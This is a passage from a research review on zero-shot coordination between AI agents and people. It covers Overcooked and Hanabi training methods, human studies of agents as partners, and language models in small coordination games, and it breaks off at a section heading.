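1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random seed. Because they never meet, they can settle on different conventions.
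2. Save copies of each agent during training and keep three: the untrained agent, a copy that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners of varying skill at no extra training cost.
3. Freeze these partners so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the set.

If μ₁ to μ₉₆ are the policies of the frozen partners, the new agent looks for the policy π that maximises its average return with them:

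(1/96) Σ J(π, μₖ)

The partners cannot adapt to the agent, so it has to adjust to each of them. If some partners go clockwise around the kitchen and others anticlockwise, it has to cope with both. It also has to do more of the work when its partner is a beginner.

In these tests, varied skill among the partners mattered more than a large number of conventions. Agents trained with all 96 partners, including the weaker ones, delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with a human proxy, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with the 32 finished partners. Reducing the number of separate training runs from 32 to four, still with three copies from each, lowered the average only to 8.4 soups. Increasing the number of runs to 128 raised it only to 10.8.

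Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 US residents through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents in random order. They received $4 plus 10 cents for every soup. The bonus averaged $6.74, so a person and an agent together delivered between three and four soups a minute on average.

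Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or a clone-trained agent (p < 0.001 for each). They did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen, and participants preferred this agent overall. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

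Human data may still be useful. The clone-trained agent practised with a clone that learned from half the data in just five recorded games per kitchen, so more recordings might have made the agent more competitive.

Fictitious co-play also assumes that the designer knows what the team is trying to achieve. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where this assumption fails. Cooks there can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves, so simulated partners that maximise the score all learn to make onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, the fictitious co-play agent spoils their soup, because none of its training partners made tomato soup. The paper proposes adding training partners with a range of preferences, even those that lower the official score. The designer then has to guess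 which preferences people might have.

### Generating new partners

Several methods try to make the partners more varied. MEP (maximum entropy population) rewards a population for choosing varied actions. CoMeDi, introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains each new partner to score well with copies of itself but badly with the existing partners, which pushes it towards a different convention.

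Rewarding low scores may teach a partner to open with a move that its own copies recognise, then play badly on purpose with anyone who gives the wrong reply. CoMeDi discourages this by also training partners from positions reached in mixed-team games.

A finite set of partners can still leave gaps. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces GAMMA, a method that trains a model to produce any number of new partners. The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two neural networks. The encoder compresses a recorded game into a list of 16 numbers, z, that describes how one player behaved. The decoder takes z and that player's history in the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Giving the decoder a randomly drawn z creates a new partner, whose style may lie between those of several players in the data.

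If μ_z is the partner that the decoder produces from z, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, μ_z)]

where E is the average over random values of z. Every training game can have a new partner.

The recordings can come from simulated players, people or both. When there are only a few human games, Liang and colleagues first train the model on 100,000 simulated games and then adjust it with the human ones. They also run the human games through the encoder, calculate the average z, and draw new partners from around that average, so the agent spends less time with partners who behave unlike any human player in the data.

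In the human study, 80 people recruited through Prolific played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. Liang and colleagues used Counter Circuit and a harder version of it, Multi-strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. The table gives the average scores.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
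|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of the same human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA model of MEP and human games, centred on the human ones | 91.1 | 93.1 |

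The generated partners usually helped, but in Counter Circuit the improvement over the MEP population was not significant, and in Multi-strategy Counter the model of the human games did slightly worse than a simple clone. The last version in the table had the highest average in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in the harder kitchen was not significant (p = 0.43).

The CoMeDi results show a limit of the approach. Two cooks can ruin a pot beyond recovery if one is making onion soup and the other tomato soup, and CoMeDi's safeguards against sabotage kept such incompatible partners out of its population. CoMeDi's agents never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did agents trained with a GAMMA model of that population. The GAMMA model can combine the styles in its data, but here it did not generate the missing style that uses tomatoes.

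The study also reversed the 2021 ranking, with the clone-trained agent scoring about twice as much as the fictitious co-play agent in Counter Circuit and more than twice as much in the harder kitchen. One possible reason is that Liang and colleagues used 8 training runs for fictitious co-play instead of 32 and trained their clones on more human data. Neither study shows which method is better in general, because both tested only particular versions of the two methods.

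### Searching for difficult partners

Drawing partners at random wastes practice on those the agent already plays well with. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second program, the adversary, to find difficult partners. Their method, GOAT, freezes a GAMMA model of an MEP population. The adversary can choose only the decoder's input, z, so it cannot train the simulated partners to sabotage the game.

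An adversary that simply looked for the lowest score would still choose useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried this, it often chose partners that did badly with anyone, including one that stood still in a corner. GOAT therefore maximises a quantity called regret:

regret = J(μ_z, μ_z) − J(μ_z, π)

The first term is the partner's score with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with the agent in training. If a partner scores 200 points with its copy and 80 with the agent, the regret is 120, and the agent evidently has something to learn. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy, so its regret cannot be above zero. The agent and the adversary train in turn, and once the agent has learned to play with one kind of partner, the adversary moves on to another.

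This measure can overlook some useful partners. Someone who cooks but never serves would earn nothing when paired with a copy of themselves, so the adversary has no reason to choose such a partner. A good assistant could do well with that person by serving the soup.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played one game with each of six agents, in random order. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the best previous method in the study. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = 0.35) or from an agent trained with the MEP population (p = 1.0). The researchers suggest that all three were already close to the maximum score there. The comparison did not include the version of GAMMA centred on human games, which had scored highest in the earlier study.

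The reported p-values are implausibly small for so few games. One comparison in Multi-strategy Counter has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, even though the 40 participants played only one game with each agent. The calculation may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values indicate.

### One partner in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent might learn general ways of cooperating, even in self-play, if it had to work in any kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program that could generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, puts pots, ingredients, plates and serving points in random places, and sometimes rotates the whole kitchen.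 It makes sure the cooks can reach what they need. The agents did not train in the standard kitchens themselves.

The agent plays only with copies of itself, and looks for the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, π, m)]

where m is the kitchen and E is the average over the generated kitchens. In a single kitchen, an agent can memorise a sequence such as "go to the third square and pick something up". This fails when the onions move, so the agent has to find out where things are and what still needs doing. The same skill helps when a new partner leaves an onion in an unexpected place.

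Jha and colleagues first showed the effect in a simple game where two agents must reach different green squares. Self-play agents trained on one layout developed fixed habits, such as red going up and blue going down, and failed with strangers who had learned the opposite. Agents trained on many layouts scored 0.931 with strangers on a layout they had never seen; a perfect partner would score 0.955.

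The comparison in Overcooked included fictitious co-play and E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act randomly some of the time and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. Agents trained by either method in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens. Agents trained in many kitchens could work in the new ones. In the five standard kitchens, they also did better on average with unfamiliar simulated partners than agents trained by either method.

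When Jha and colleagues combined their method, which varies the kitchens, with E3T, which varies the partners, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The combined agent learned more slowly and may have needed a larger network and more training.

Eighty people recruited through Prolific took part in the human study, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agent trained in many kitchens had never seen either of these, but it scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play, which had trained in them. It scored lower than E3T but had fewer collisions with people, and participants rated it more highly.

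### Who took part

The table summarises the human studies. Scores are not comparable across studies because game lengths and agent versions varied.

| Study | Participants | Time spent playing |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 Mechanical Turk workers | Five games of about a minute, all with one kind of agent |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 US residents on Prolific | 20 one-minute games, about four with each kind of agent |
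| Liang and colleagues | 80 people on Prolific | One-minute games with nine agents |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 English speakers on Prolific | Games of 200 steps, in a session of about 30 minutes |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 people on Prolific | Six games, one with each agent |

Most participants spent only a few minutes with any one agent. In the GAMMA study, 83% of participants were under 38, about half described themselves as new to Overcooked, and scores rose with practice. These results therefore describe first encounters between an agent and online volunteers who were still learning the game, and cannot show how the two would work together after a month.

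Knowing that a partner is an AI can also change how people play, as the excluded games in the 2019 study suggest. The questionnaires in the GAMMA and GOAT studies called the partner "the agent", so participants had at least a strong hint that it was an AI. The agents also knew the official goal in advance, as in most research on ad hoc teamwork.

### Unfamiliar states and clashing conventions

An agent can fail with a stranger because their conventions are incompatible, or because the stranger has created a situation the agent has never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the original Overcooked mostly tests the second problem.

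They illustrate the difference with a variation on Cat and Dog. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light one of two bulbs, an even-numbered one for one animal and an odd-numbered one for the other. Bob can therefore always identify the animal from the bulb's number, without a private code. Even so, self-play agents failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

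To find out how much this matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in self-play. They then trained another ten whose practice games could start in unusual situations:

1. They paired the agents with one another and recorded the games.
2. They saved every tenth state from the recordings, including where the cooks stood and what lay on the counters.
3. Each agent went back to self-play, starting its games from randomly chosen saved states.
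4. They repeated the process ten times during training.

The agents learned to continue from situations that other agents had created, but they never practised with one another. The table shows the average scores in the original kitchens.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: strangers | With saved states: own partner | With saved states: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
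| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already did as well with strangers as with their own partners. In the other three, the saved states considerably raised scores with strangers and eliminated nearly all complete failures. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

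The evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim. In the three kitchens where agents struggled with strangers, the saved states closed a little over half of the total gap between the two scores. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where the cooks must agree on a direction. All ten agents also used the same collection of saved states, which may have made their habits more alike.

These tests involved no people, and human partners may differ in the conventions they follow. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that people playing Overcooked follow several conventions. The one found by ordinary self-play suited about half of the situations where conventions mattered, and an agent needed to know others to handle the rest.

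Still, the objection changes how to read the earlier results. Weak partners, erratic clones and random kitchens may help mainly because they all lead an agent into unusual situations, a possibility Carroll and colleagues considered in 2019. High scores with people in the original game are evidence that the agent is a robust partner, but weak evidence that it can work out what a partner's signals mean.

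### A kitchen with hidden recipes

OvercookedV2 makes communication necessary by limiting each cook's view and varying the recipe. In the new test kitchens, only one of the two cooks can see which recipe to make, and a wrong delivery can cost points. There are three kinds of test, each with a simple and a more complex layout:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook, at a small cost. This is like removing the barrier in Cat and Dog. Agents trained together avoid the cost by inventing a code, such as putting a particular ingredient on the counter.
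- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. Strangers have to try out signals and use the results to agree on a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, the cooks get no feedback. The one who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the other has to understand why.

The table gives average scores with strangers trained by the same method. For comparison, self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 with their own partners.

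| Test | Self-play | Self-play with saved states | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, complex | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Protocol Formation, complex | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, complex | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

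Experience of unusual states helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but most of the gap remained in the other tests. Fictitious co-play did best in the first four rows, though its scores were still low, and it did worst in Demo Cook. Gessler and colleagues note that they used a fairly small population, so a larger one might do better. In Protocol Formation, however, no fixed code will work with every stranger.

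### Partners that avoid certain states

A more recent method deliberately creates partners with different habits. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise simulated partners for entering certain states of the game. In its simplest form, the partner's reward is

r̃ = r − α if the next state is blocked, and r̃ = r otherwise

where r is the usual reward and α is the size of the penalty. A partner that would normally go through the top of the kitchen may learn to go through the bottom if the top is blocked. By changing the blocked states, the designer can get many competent partners that do the same job differently. The agent itself earns the normal reward and does not know which states its partner is avoiding. It practises with these partners and with copies of itself in equal proportion.

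Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make a partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much reward the partner loses when it blocks each state, and gradually blocks the states that cause larger losses less often.

Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents start in the centre of a grid and must reach four different goals. The agents can be assigned to the goals in 24 ways, so separately trained teams usually clash. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 990 points with their own partners and 77 with unfamiliar ones. With unfamiliar partners, fictitious co-play averaged 236 points, GAMMA 146 and state blocking 957. They also report that state blocking works well in the original Overcooked and with people.

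This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to handle many different divisions of labour without meeting its partners beforehand. It does not answer the objection in OvercookedV2, because every agent in the four-goal game can see the whole grid, as can the cooks in the original Overcooked. An agent can watch where the others are heading and take the goal that is left. When only one cook knows the recipe, the other can watch closely and still not know what its partner means by putting an onion on the counter.

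## What people say about their AI partners and who does the work

A team score depends on both players, so it does not show how much the agent contributed. The person may have done most of the work or learned to work around the agent's habits. Some researchers have therefore asked people what they think of their AI partners, and others have recorded how often each player used the other's work.

### A rule-based partner and a learned one

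In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues compared people's reactions to two agents in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. The agents were SmartBot, the hand-written program, and an Other-Play agent, trained with a method meant to help it cooperate with strangers. Twenty-nine people, most of them experienced players, played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

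The researchers expected people to prefer the Other-Play agent and score higher with it. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better Hanabi player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent and still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

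The 19 people who rated themselves as most experienced disliked the Other-Play agent more than the other ten did, although the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. After the Other-Play agent didn't use several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people also reported little mental effort with this agent because they had given up trying to cooperate, so a low workload rating is not always a good sign.

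### Eight agents and 241 people

A study with two agents cannot show whether people dislike learned partners in general or only this one. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, therefore tested eight:

- three rule-based programs: SmartBot, HolmesBot and one that chose its moves at random
- an Other-Play agent
- an agent trained with Any-Play, a method that rewards variety during training
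- three agents trained by off-belief learning, at levels 1, 2 and 4.

Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another. The computer chose the two agents at random, and participants knew them only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". The first game with each agent was practice, and participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score in the remaining games.

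After each set of games, participants said how much they agreed with statements about the agent. Siu and colleagues added six of the answers into a teamwork rating, reported on a scale from 0 to 35. The six statements covered whether the pair had good teamwork, whether each player understood the other's intentions, whether the agent was predictable, whether the person trusted it, and whether the team would do well in future.

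The off-belief agents were among the best rated, and the random agent was rated lowest. People can therefore prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, which the 2021 study had left in doubt. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues describe this as consistent with their earlier result, but it lacks the clear preference for SmartBot found in 2021. The difference may be due to experience, since many people in the larger study were new to Hanabi, and novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents similarly.

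### What goes with a good rating

Siu and colleagues then looked for features of the agents that correlated with high ratings. They measured most of these features in games among AI agents, hoping to find one that designers could measure without recruiting people. The table shows some of the correlations. A value of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the measure and the rating, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

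| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person who gave the rating | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with its own copies | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Share of turns spent discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
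| Share of turns spent playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Share of turns spent playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The second column is more informative because it excludes the random player, which is obviously a bad partner. Without that agent, the team's score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20² = 0.04). People tended to prefer agents they scored well with, but a pair's score is a weak predictor of how the person rated the agent.

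Cross-play scores with unrelated agents did not predict how well an agent did with people. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents did best on this test, averaging 16.4 and 16.1 points, while the off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8. With people, the off-belief agents scored higher and received higher ratings. The choice of test partners may have contributed to this mismatch, because several of them came from the same family of learning methods as the Other-Play agent.

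Teamwork ratings varied most steeply with how often an agent discarded a card it knew to be playable, falling by about nine points for each additional percentage point of its turns. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this on more than 0.5% of its turns, so a difference of a full percentage point lies outside the data. Over the range the agents covered, the fitted line falls by about 4.5 points. Playing a card known to be playable has a much gentler slope, about 0.6 rating points per percentage point, but the agents varied more in how often they did it, from 6.7% to 13.1% of turns, and the line rises by about 4 points over that range. The two habits are therefore about equally good at telling these agents apart.

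More participants would not make these estimates much more precise, because each agent has a single average for each habit and the second column therefore compares only seven agents. Off-belief agents rarely waste playable cards, but they differ from the others in many other ways, any of which could be why people liked them. The team's score is also at a disadvantage as a predictor in this comparison. It comes from three games with one person, so it depends on the shuffle and that person's skill, whereas the agents' averages come from many games.

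More direct evidence that obvious mistakes matter comes from a button participants could press whenever they found the agent's last move questionable. In 43% of the presses after the agent played a card, its information already established that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the presses after a discard, its information established that the card was playable. Both kinds of move are rare, so people evidently noticed them. Siu and colleagues suggest that an agent should either avoid moves that merely look like mistakes, even if they would help later, or explain them beforehand.

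People sometimes think better of the AI partner that scores higher. In the Overcooked experiment by Li and colleagues, TALENTS scored highest, and people found it more fluent to work with and trusted it more than the agent that had learned a single policy for a whole population of partners.

### Who uses whose work

Opinions do not show who did the work either. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured this from recordings of play in Overcooked. They described each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. Picking up an onion from the counter, for example, requires an onion to be there. An action b by one cook depends on an earlier action a by the other if

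add(a) ⊆ pre(b)

where add(a) is the set of facts that a makes true and pre(b) is the set that b requires. If the person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up, the two actions form such a pair.

Some exchanges achieve nothing, such as two cooks passing the same onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues therefore call an exchange constructive only if the object eventually contributes to the goal, the giver does not get it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

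They tested four agents trained with populations of simulated partners, each by a different method: fictitious co-play, MEP, HSP and a similar method called COLE. The kitchens were Forced Coordination, where the cooks need each other's help, and Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone.

The clearest test used a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. The agents left between 76% and 100% of these onions unused. Fictitious co-play and HSP scored nothing. COLE averaged 36 points and MEP 43, which is about two soups a game, with less than one constructive exchange. Had they gone along with the partner's plan, there would have been 4.4 exchanges with COLE and 6.6 with MEP. These two agents earned their points mostly by fetching onions themselves and leaving their partner's on the counter.

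Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. The table shows the average results with people.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: constructive exchanges | Counter Circuit: human offers unused | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: constructive exchanges | Forced Coordination: human offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
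| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, teams with more constructive exchanges scored higher, with a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. The layout explains part of this difference. Each soup in Forced Coordination requires four exchanges, because three onions and a plate have to cross the counter, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. The best teams there scored 100 to 120 points, or five to six soups, with 20 to 25 exchanges. The Counter Circuit result is more informative because it shows that a team can deliver nearly four soups while its members hardly use each other's work.

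This does not mean that the agent was useless. Two cooks working separately can make more soup than one, and an agent that makes its own soups adds to the score. To measure that contribution, a researcher could compare the pair's score with what the same person earns beside an idle partner:

contribution = J(agent, person) − J(idle partner, person)

The number of exchanges instead measures whether the agent responds when a person tries to work with it. Unlike the scripted partner, a person may have put an onion on the counter only to free their hands, so some of the unused "offers" in the human experiment may not have been offers.

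In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave three of the agents extra reward during training for constructive exchanges, a measure of cooperation. The number of exchanges rose, but the teams' scores stayed about the same. Any benefit would have to come from working better with people who want to cooperate, which the training runs did not test.

### Rating people and programs on the same scale

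In the Hanabi study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), participants rated human and artificial partners with the same two questionnaires. The comparison helps check whether people rate every program badly, which would make low ratings weak evidence about any particular agent. The first questionnaire measures perceived cooperativity, including whether the partner made its aims clear, behaved predictably and responded to guidance. The second covers the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the participant's own.

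Ninety-four students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Sense of being a team | Partner's contribution | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
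| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Participants rated the rule-based agent almost as highly as the human partner, so people do not simply mark down every program. The small remaining difference could even be prejudice, because participants learned whether their partner was a person or a program after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires.

The learned agent had trained with Piers as its only partner, and Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that agents trained this way mostly play well only with partners from their training. People were therefore comparing a particularly narrow learned agent with a program modelled on human play, so the learned agent's low ratings do not restore support for the 2021 conclusion about learned agents.

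Participants rated their own contribution about the same with all three partners. Those who thought the learned agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher when playing with it. The ratings may have varied little between partners because Hanabi gives players little choice about whether to cooperate, and answers to these questions were not very consistent with one another. Still, people's accounts of how much they did are probably a poor guide to who did the work. Attig and colleagues have not yet compared their questionnaires with objective results such as scores or errors.

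### People adapt to the agent

People change how they play as they get to know a partner. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, although neither agent learned between games. The partner also changed between sets, so this improvement probably came from practice with the game. Scores also tended to rise within each set, which is consistent with people getting used to a particular agent, but that trend was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

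This is useful for the team, but experiments often leave little room for it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies in which people worked with an AI system's output, for example to classify images. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Only ten studies told participants, in at least some conditions, whether their answers were right, which people need to know to learn when to trust the AI. With this feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it slightly worse, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, and taking advice differs from acting together, so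 this is only suggestive evidence for games such as Overcooked.

An agent can also make it easier for people to adapt. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes Overcooked agents that organise their work into subtasks people also recognise, on the theory that this makes the agents easier to follow. Adding this structure to fictitious co-play raised scores in games with people, who also found the agent more fluent, trusted it more and felt that it helped them adapt to the task.

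When people adapt to an agent, it can look more flexible than it is. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery when people played Overcooked with their state-blocking agent, and they interpret the low number as a sign that the agent adapts to different people. But the number could also be low because people stepped aside, as they often did with Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents.

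In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when both partners adapt. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks must choose the same one of three salads without talking, and each must supply one of its two ingredients. Agents using existing methods succeeded in about 95% of games with simulated partners that did not adapt to them, but in 35% to 56% of games with partners that did. The adaptive partners had learned to wait to see which salad the other cook would make. The agents usually waited too, so the pair often got stuck.

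NestRL trains agents in stages, starting with hand-written programs whose behaviour is fixed. A second group of agents learns to adapt to those programs and then stops learning. The final agent trains with the second group, so it practises with partners that respond to what it does. In a salad-making game, it learned to choose a salad first in about 80% of games, and its partners usually followed. Its success rate was 82%. In a variation where each partner could make only some of the salads, it learned to pick up an ingredient and watch how the partner reacted. If the partner could not use that ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable salad 61% of the time.

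Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five games with this agent and two rounds with PACE, the strongest of the existing methods. They completed 80% of the salads with NestRL and 52% with PACE. Success rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and people rated NestRL considerably more adaptive.

As in the CooT experiment, the rising scores do not show which partner was adapting. In simulation, the agent succeeded largely by deciding first and letting its partner follow. If it did the same with people, some of the improvement came from participants learning to follow the agent, even though they credited the agent with adapting.

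The pair's choice of salad did not affect the score. If a person had privately wanted one of the three, an agent that always chose first could have had the same success rate while regularly making the wrong salad. Biswas and colleagues leave such hidden goals to future work.

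## Language models as unfamiliar partners

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually receive a game's actions as bare numbers, and what they come to mean depends on the training run. A language model instead receives a description of the game in words, and it has already learned from predicting text that red is a colour, that 1 comes before 2 and that people in Britain drive on the left. Two models from different companies therefore share much of this background before they play together, and they share some of it with people. If the task allows messages, the models can also use them to clarify what a signal means.

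### Hints that resemble what they mean

*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper and can wave a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries. The signal needs no earlier agreement because the hat and the fruit are the same colour. An ordinary neural network has trouble finding such signals because each action is just one of its outputs, and nothing connects "wave the red hat" with the red fruit.

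Ma and colleagues studied the problem with a game called Hint-Guess. Two players, a hinter and a guesser, hold five cards each, face up. Every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. One of the guesser's cards is the target, but only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the pair scores 1 point if the guesser picks the target.

If the hinter has a card identical to the target, the choice is obvious, but other cases take more thought. Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2A, the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the target is 2A. Most people would show 3C, although it has nothing in common with the target. The guesser can work out that the hinter would have shown 1B if 1B had been the target.

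Ordinary networks trained in self-play averaged 0.85 with their own partners and 0.27 with strangers, which is about the same as random play. Other-Play raised the score with strangers only to 0.35. Off-belief learning did no better than chance even with its own partners, because it relies on the literal content of hints, and hints in this game have no literal content.

Ma and colleagues then described each possible action to the network in the same form as the cards, so that it could compare the two, and still trained it by ordinary self-play. Separate training runs now fell into two groups. Agents in the first group hinted with the card most similar to the target, and those in the second with the least similar. With strangers from their own group, the first group averaged 0.77 and the second 0.71. Agents from different groups averaged close to zero together.

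Ten students then played 15 games each as the hinter, and the researchers showed the recorded hints to other students and to agents from the first group. The students guessed right 75% of the time, and the agents, which had not trained on any human data, 77%. The agents also picked the same card as the student in 81% of games. However, the same training had also produced agents that read every hint the opposite way, and the researchers did not test those with people. Comparing actions with observations reduced thousands of possible codes to two, but someone still had to know which of those codes people use.

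### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models can use this kind of shared knowledge with partners they have never met. They used nine games, each small enough to show what went wrong:

- Cat and Dog, in which Alice can signal with a light bulb or pay to remove the barrier.
- Ad-Hoc Conventions, which is ten rounds of much the same problem with coloured levers in place of the animals, so that the players can form a code as they go.
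- A harder version of Ad-Hoc Conventions, in which Alice presses a button without knowing which signal it will show Bob.
- Two versions of Tiny Hanabi, in which the first player's move can tell the second player which card the first one holds.
- Permuted Levers, in which two players try to pull the same one of five levers, and each sees the levers in a different order.
- A matrix game, in which one player picks a row and the other a column.
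- Narrow Tunnel, in which two players have to swap places through a gap with room for one. It copies a filmed incident in which two Waymo cars each kept trying to give way.
- Brittle Bridge, in which both players have to cross a bridge that collapses if they stay on it together for too long.

The models played in two ways. As a text agent, a model read the rules and what had happened so far, then chose its next move. As a code agent, it wrote a program for both roles in advance, and the researchers paired its code for one role with someone else's code for the other. The researchers told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim to do well with them.

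In Cat and Dog, text agents from different companies scored well below the 5 points that Alice can guarantee by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, treated neither code as better than the other but used "on" for the cat, on the grounds that "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted "on" as naturally meaning the dog. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned the light on for either animal, so Bob could not use it to tell which one they had seen.

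Code agents had the same trouble. Their programs averaged 9.75 points when both halves came from the same program, 2.41 when they came from different programs by the same model, and −0.51 when they came from programs by different models. Many programs relied on order. Some matched the cat, the first animal alphabetically, with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched the cat with "off". Alphabetical order is also unreliable because it depends on the language. A German description would put *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat).

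A model with a stable idea of the natural code could at least score 10 with its own copies, as Gemini 3 Pro did. But when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%, and turned on the light every time instead. It acted as though the two copies shared a code, even though it had no code to share.

### When names help

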